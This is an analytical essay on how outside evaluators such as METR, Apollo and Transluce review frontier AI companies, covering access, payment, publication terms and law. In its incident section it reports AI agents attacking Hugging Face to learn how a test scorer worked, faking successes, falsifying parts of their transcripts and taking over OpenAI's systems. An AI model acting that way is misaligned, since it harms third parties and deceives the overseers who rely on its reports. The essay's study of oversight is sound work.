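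The outsiders seem to have been more surprised. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In June, Anthropic had described the research abilities of Mythos 5 as on the expected trend, and reported that METR's tests were consistent with this. Those tests may have been accurate, since testing one model is a poor way to detect a change in the pace of a whole series. METR could see the change more clearly once it had the scores of three internal models, which had finished training between July and October.

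It is less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought from reading her colleagues' report that it had. But if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old rate. That is slightly below the threshold, though the uncertainty is much larger than the gap. The August report and METR's estimate could also both be correct, because the report covered events up to 15 July and the estimate was for October. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy.

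Readers can't check much of this. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish, who wrote "We redacted a lot" and explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a safety argument. METR accepted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. That is still better than relying on Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in how investors saw its progress.

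### Investigating an incident

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

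OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. In their first report to the company, the investigators raised questions about how it had put together the data, and OpenAI asked them back to clear these up. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

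OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and seven questions about the agents. The investigators could publish the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information.

| Question | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack |
| How readily did they join? | Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part |
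| What did they want? | Mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked |
| Did they recognise that the attack was outside their task? | Yes, but they joined anyway, largely to help the other agents |
| Are the transcripts reliable? | Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those examined |
| Why did many agents stop early on 12 July? | Not known |
| How well did OpenAI investigate, and would its planned fixes work? | Outside the scope |

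OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The investigators explained much more fully why the agents behaved as they did. By the time they attacked Hugging Face, many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible. They wanted to make a false success look genuine, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check. Guarding the test answers better, the obvious remedy, could have protected OpenAI against an attack meant to steal them, but it would not have dealt with this motive.

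OpenAI's staff already knew about the attack and had the records. Their own investigation was still under way, and their published report drew partly on the outsiders' work, so it is hard to tell what each group found first. OpenAI had probably not yet looked closely at much of this material. Three experienced outsiders with no other duties could do so while OpenAI's staff were still containing the damage.

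#### What six days could not settle

The investigators' scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI to learn why staff let tests continue after the June alert. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

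They also had far too much to read, including some extremely long transcripts, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI's data did not capture all of the communication between the agents they were studying. The investigators at first thought that a word that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of one of these agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised a good deal of the work. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they might have published a mistaken account of which agents were coordinating the others.

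The redactions were lighter than those at Anthropic later that year. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report, with paraphrases of some of the others. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

METR needs good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside evaluators in. They wrote that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their claims. Outside evaluators may hesitate to criticize a company for fear of not being invited back, much as an employee would for fear of losing a job.

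#### Preparing for an investigation

An outside investigation can be useful before it begins, because employees who have to hand over a complete set of records will check whether it is complete. Anthropic's staff found the January break-in by Opus 4.6 only because they were gathering transcripts for METR.

Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four of its incidents independently. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no report on them, so it is too early to say whether METR will find anything that Anthropic's two searches missed.

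### When outsiders share the blind spot

Outside evaluators can miss the same problems that internal teams miss. Irregular was independent of the four AI companies that hired it to test their models, but it shared Anthropic's mistaken belief about the internet connection.

METR has a similarly central position. Besides the five reviews and the investigation at OpenAI, it published tests of several unreleased models during those 13 months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No internal team could compare the four companies this way, because rivals would not show it their records. But if METR overlooks a kind of failure at one company, it may do so at every company it reviews, and each will believe that somebody independent has checked.

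The remedy is to bring in more outside evaluators and to draw them from a wider range of fields. METR's researchers know a great deal about AI agents, but a psychologist who has never evaluated a model might be more likely to notice that a chatbot is encouraging a lonely user to stop seeing friends.

Reliance on company data is harder to fix. Wijk and colleagues got a better dataset because they explained what was wrong with the earlier ones and OpenAI agreed to replace them. Evaluators can make this easier by asking how staff selected the records, what they left out, and how many exist in total. They should also check that the company's search returns all known incidents.

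### Matching the outsiders to the question

A company that wants to find unforeseen failures should start with testing by outsiders who know things its staff don't, and let them choose some of the questions. If it withholds its list of known problems until they finish, the two sides can compare lists to see what staff missed. At Anthropic in 2025, this would have shown which problems Apollo found on its own and which staff had already seen.

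Outside review of a risk report suits a different worry, that the company has persuaded itself. The reviewer should see the raw survey answers and test results along with the argument, while the company can still change it. METR's review of the February report appeared in May, when Opus 4.6 was already in wide use. Its objection about partial automation would have been more useful while the survey was still being designed.

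An outside investigator should also start early, while the records still exist and before the company has settled on an explanation. The investigation should cover what staff knew and decided as well as what the model did. Otherwise, even if the investigator explains the model's behaviour well, the company may be left to judge its own conduct.

A company can tell over a year or so whether these arrangements are working. If staff already knew about nearly everything the outsiders reported, the outsiders were probably working from the company's own list of worries or had too little time to look beyond it. If the outsiders keep finding things staff had never looked at, the company should ask why its own team lacks the time or permission to look.

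## Choosing and paying outside evaluators, and agreeing on access and publication

For any outside evaluation, someone must choose and pay the evaluators, set the scope of their work, decide what they may see and whom they may question, and agree with them on what they can publish. At present the company being assessed controls most of these decisions, so even a skilled and honest evaluator can miss a failure that falls outside what the contract lets them examine.

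### Who chooses and who pays

A company usually picks its own evaluators and decides whether to invite them back. Under guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), developers may bring in assessors at whatever times and depths the developers themselves judge most likely to produce meaningful results.

Payment arrangements vary more. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid some private consultants but had not made payment depend on what they found. Separating payment from findings removes the most direct financial pressure, but a consultant who hopes for another contract still has a reason to soften criticism.

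Nobody has run an experiment on how much this affects AI evaluators. The best evidence comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

#### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat required many of its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left about half of 473 factories under the old rules and made several changes for the rest:

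1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the share was 59% in the repeat measurements. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Duflo and colleagues also found an improvement when they compared the same audit firms' work under both sets of rules. The firms evidently already knew how to measure pollution accurately, and they reported it more honestly once doing so no longer put their income at risk.

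The factories with the new audits also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Presumably they expected trouble from a regulator that now had accurate readings. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audit scheme in 2015.

#### What carries over to AI companies

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI evaluators who depend on a company for work, because they have much the same reason to please it as the Gujarati auditors had. But the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together.

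The method is harder to copy because much of an AI evaluator's work is a matter of judgement. A technician can measure a factory chimney's emissions against a legal limit, and a second technician can return to check the reading. By contrast, METR agreed with Anthropic that certain risks were low but rejected part of the company's argument, and no instrument could have settled that disagreement.

Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. Few organisations can study how a company trained a model, and choosing among them at random might assign biologists to test for deception. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish factories, whereas an AI evaluator can often report only to the company and the public.

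Repeat checks would be the easiest part to adopt. Suppose an evaluator classifies 200 transcripts and a second evaluator re-examines 20 of them, chosen at random. If the first evaluator misjudged one transcript in ten, the second has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of coming across at least one error. The evaluators would need to know about the checks in advance, since part of the benefit comes from expecting them.

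Paying evaluators from a central fund would require somebody to run it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, offers a model. It charges banks fees on a set schedule and sends its own examiners, so a bank pays for its examination without choosing who carries it out.

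Some evaluators avoid the problem by refusing the company's money. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit will take no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks. METR also declines payment from AI companies and depends on donors. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, enough to stay open if it lost one company's goodwill. Readers should be able to look up the donors and their ties to AI companies.

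A company has influence over the evaluators it chooses even if they refuse payment. OpenAI can end its work with Transluce whether or not it pays, and an evaluator without access to a leading company's models has little to evaluate.

### What other business the evaluator has

An evaluator may also have something to lose outside the evaluation. The clearest case is Accenture, which announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025, along with a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, an anonymous blog post (claudenews, 2026), describes Accenture as a customer for Anthropic's coding tool, a partner in installing Claude for other businesses, and something close to a reseller.

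Anthropic's defence, according to claudenews, is that Accenture's experience of how businesses use Claude helps it evaluate the system. That is partly true, because people who install a system often see failures that its makers never do. But Accenture might also hesitate to publish a finding that would alarm clients it had just advised to use Claude.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet that standard, since it is so large that Anthropic's fee is presumably a small part of its income. But Accenture also earns money when Claude sells, a conflict the standard does not cover. A better rule would have the evaluator disclose all income connected with the company's products and keep anyone who sells them away from the evaluation.

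Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, studies the internal workings of models. According to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. However, its work will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to debug training, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. That work could be valuable for safety, but readers shouldn't count it as an independent check.

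People as well as money move between these organisations. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A long cooling-off period stops evaluators from using their work to seek a job at the company they are assessing. It also discourages talented people from becoming evaluators, because they would be giving up their most likely next employer.

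### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed his company to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. Those in the third have access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to the second tier's. Six METR employees are in the third tier. SecureBio is in the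 first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

OpenAI negotiated a separate agreement with each of its four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will help monitor training.

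Three of the agreements are public in enough detail to compare:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks, after OpenAI approves each member |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
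| What is off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for feasibility, security or trade secrets | Anything beyond the agreed list, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves contacts in advance | OpenAI approves contacts in advance |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

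#### What evaluators may see

METR's staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment. If a question is important enough, it generally expects to share even a model's architecture after an internal review. This access allows the evaluators to come across problems in documents they weren't looking for, which is how people often find unexpected failures.

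Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although it can read the models' full written reasoning, run some of its own tests and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It must request anything else. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Companies could adopt this publication clause at almost no expense, and it gives them a reason not to refuse requests casually.

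The ability to request information helps evaluators only when they know the information exists. The teams that succeeded in the hidden-objective experiment could search all the training data without requesting particular documents.

#### Who sets the scope

OpenAI and each assessor agreed on a scope in advance. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.

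Testing claims like these is useful because a wrong one could be dangerous, but it can also limit outsiders to the risks the company already has in mind. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined outside assessments as work that confirms, or adds evidence to, the company's claims about important capabilities and safeguards. A year later, OpenAI wanted the embedded assessors to go further and "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

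Transluce's assignment comes closest to that ambition. It will examine which kinds of behaviour OpenAI's tests leave out, which is something like an outside coverage audit. The follow-on study the two organisations intend to run in early 2027 may be even more useful, because it would cover how test results influence decisions to release models.

thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Staff made many of the mistakes before the Hugging Face attack, and an assessor who studied only the model would have learned nothing about them.

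#### Whom evaluators may interview

Critics of the OpenAI agreements object most to the limits on assessors' conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots".

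If someone at OpenAI who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. That rule could expose an employee who only wanted to suggest where to look. After three researchers lost their jobs that October in a dispute over what they had told outsiders, few of their colleagues are likely to risk it.

Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But the rule lets OpenAI delay publication of a true account by declining to confirm it. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

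OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. METR had proposed a stronger rule on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be the most valuable of these for finding unknown failures, because an engineer may privately tell an outsider about a half-formed worry that they wouldn't mention with a manager included.

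#### Who controls publication

Evaluators had less freedom a few months earlier. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

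Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can redact only information in categories it defined beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. The heavy redactions in METR's November review showed that even narrow categories can cover a lot of information.

OpenAI's agreements also allow redactions, and Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version, so people with authority over OpenAI's management will be able to compare it with the published one. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

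The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst term in Transluce's agreement. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model this winter, it could tell the committee but not the public or other companies that might be training something like it.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, so that attackers don't learn of it first. But such a delay needs a fixed end, and it makes little sense for a finding that no attacker could use, such as a weak argument in a risk report.

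#### The terms against the pledges

Anthropic has come close to keeping Amodei's promise, but only for one evaluator, METR, and even METR's access has real exceptions, notably model architecture. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage and give much less access. Six people also can't read everything an AI company produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warned that they would spend most of their time just keeping up, and recommended that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable.

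OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The assessors can speak only to people on an approved list and can't use the company's messaging system, so their access is hardly comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors will investigate. All three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed said that the programme retreats from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why the company was still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised more.

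The programme is still an improvement on giving evaluators a few days with a model before launch. thezvi considers all four choices credible and the investigations worthwhile, and welcomes them because they could lead to something better. It should be fairly clear by the spring of 2027 whether they will, based on the terms of Transluce's next study and whether OpenAI agrees to the broader assessment of its monitoring that METR has discussed with it.

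### Trade secrets and security

Both companies say they can't make all their files public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators are meant to read this material and give the public their conclusions. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from them because they may also work for other companies and could leak it.

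Sharing secrets with outside evaluators creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target, and its staff are probably less well protected than the companies' own.

The companies have managed much of this risk by keeping the evaluators on their premises. OpenAI will provide on-site devices for Transluce's team. Anthropic has METR's embedded staff work separately, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded staff's material. These precautions weaken the case for withholding information from evaluators who already work under them.

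Trade secrecy is a less convincing reason to withhold information from evaluators when the secret itself creates the danger. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that material a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For instance, if a new design hides a model's reasoning, an evaluator who can't learn about the design can't assess its main safety problem. A company could show such material to one or two evaluators in a secure room and let them publish what it means for safety without describing how it works.

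Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret from the company. If the company sees them, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test loses its value. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests that use secure computation to hide the evaluator's prompts from the developer. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that in one such arrangement "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests. In a confidential biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute.

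These methods suit an evaluator who has a fixed set of questions, such as whether a model has a particular ability. They would not replace people who read training records and follow up on whatever seems strange.

### What the law requires

The law has so far done little to settle these terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, addresses them most specifically. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

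The code's signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories are expected to give evaluators appropriate access, but the code leaves open what that means in practice, so two companies could both claim to comply while one offered a chat window and the other offered its training records.

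California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any. Illinois's SB 315 and two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address audits more directly. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers' models, and that certification give developers some protection in injury lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

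A register would help companies find evaluators and make it easier to exclude bad ones. SB 813's incentive is more troubling, because developers would want the certificate for protection in court and might look for the most lenient body that could grant it. Gujarat's factories could similarly choose their own auditors before the experiment. A state adopting such a scheme could reduce the danger by assigning certifiers to developers and rechecking some of their work.

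The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes a promise to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of keeping that promise, but didn't mention Altman's more demanding promise. thezvi thinks OpenAI may well be right that the agreements satisfy the accord, which suggests that the accord requires little.

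Courts may force more disclosure than any of these arrangements. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Those claims are unproven, but a judge can order a company to hand over records that it would never show outside evaluators it invited.

### Proposed standards and the people to apply them

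OpenAI is right that embedded evaluation has no accepted standard, but evaluators have begun to write standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for an assessment. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If every evaluator reported on the same list of conditions, readers could compare agreements without collecting the terms from blog posts and news reports.

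AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage started in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI, has proposed a scale for outside audits. According to MINT Research, AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A scale like this makes it harder to call every outside look at a model an "independent assessment". It would also let a government require a higher level for a more dangerous model.

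Companies may aim for the minimum that a standard requires. Standards are better at preventing obviously inadequate evaluations than at making evaluators curious. An evaluator could have the required number of days and a complete set of documents and still look only where the company pointed.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Krell thinks the comparison counts against the company, because a large bank has whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. Examiners also have a legal right to a bank's records, and the bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have only the rights their contract gives them.

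#### Too few evaluators

Better terms would not immediately increase the number of outside evaluators. METR and Apollo each supplied a team of six for a single company. METR is working inside Anthropic while preparing to study OpenAI's largest training run. The EU code exempts companies that can't find an evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage.

This shortage explains some of Anthropic's interest in Accenture, which can supply far more staff than a nonprofit. It also gives good evaluators some bargaining power. OpenAI and Anthropic both want METR's name on their programmes, and METR could refuse to put its name to an agreement that prevents private interviews. A new evaluator with no reputation would find it much harder to refuse.

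Over a few years, a pooled fund could pay to teach hospital safety investigators and fraud examiners enough about AI to be useful. They would also reduce the dependence on a small group of evaluators who know one another well. In the meantime, companies could pair them with experienced evaluators, since someone who has spent years interviewing nurses after accidents may question engineers better than a specialist in language models would.

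### Negotiating for the unexpected

An evaluator with limited bargaining power should prioritize the freedom to investigate unexpected findings over access to more documents. The contract could reserve a quarter of the working time for questions outside the agreed scope, let the evaluator speak privately to any willing employee, and promise an answer to each access request within two working days. Most of the agreements OpenAI has published tie access to a scope set before the work began, when nobody could know what the evaluator would find.

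The company can also reasonably set limits. It can require evaluators to work on its devices, submit their reports for a security review with a deadline, and stay away from material about customers. It can do all this without choosing which employees the evaluators meet.

Each side should keep the log of the evaluators' requests and the company's refusals, and the board's safety committee should read it during the work, while it can still overrule a refusal. If the log shows no requests beyond the original scope after a month, the evaluators have probably been following the plan and so have found nothing surprising. If most refusals cite trade secrets, the committee should ask an engineer from outside the project whether the material is really that sensitive. If the company replaces an evaluator soon after a critical report, it should have to tell the committee why, and the evaluator should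 be free to give the public a different explanation.
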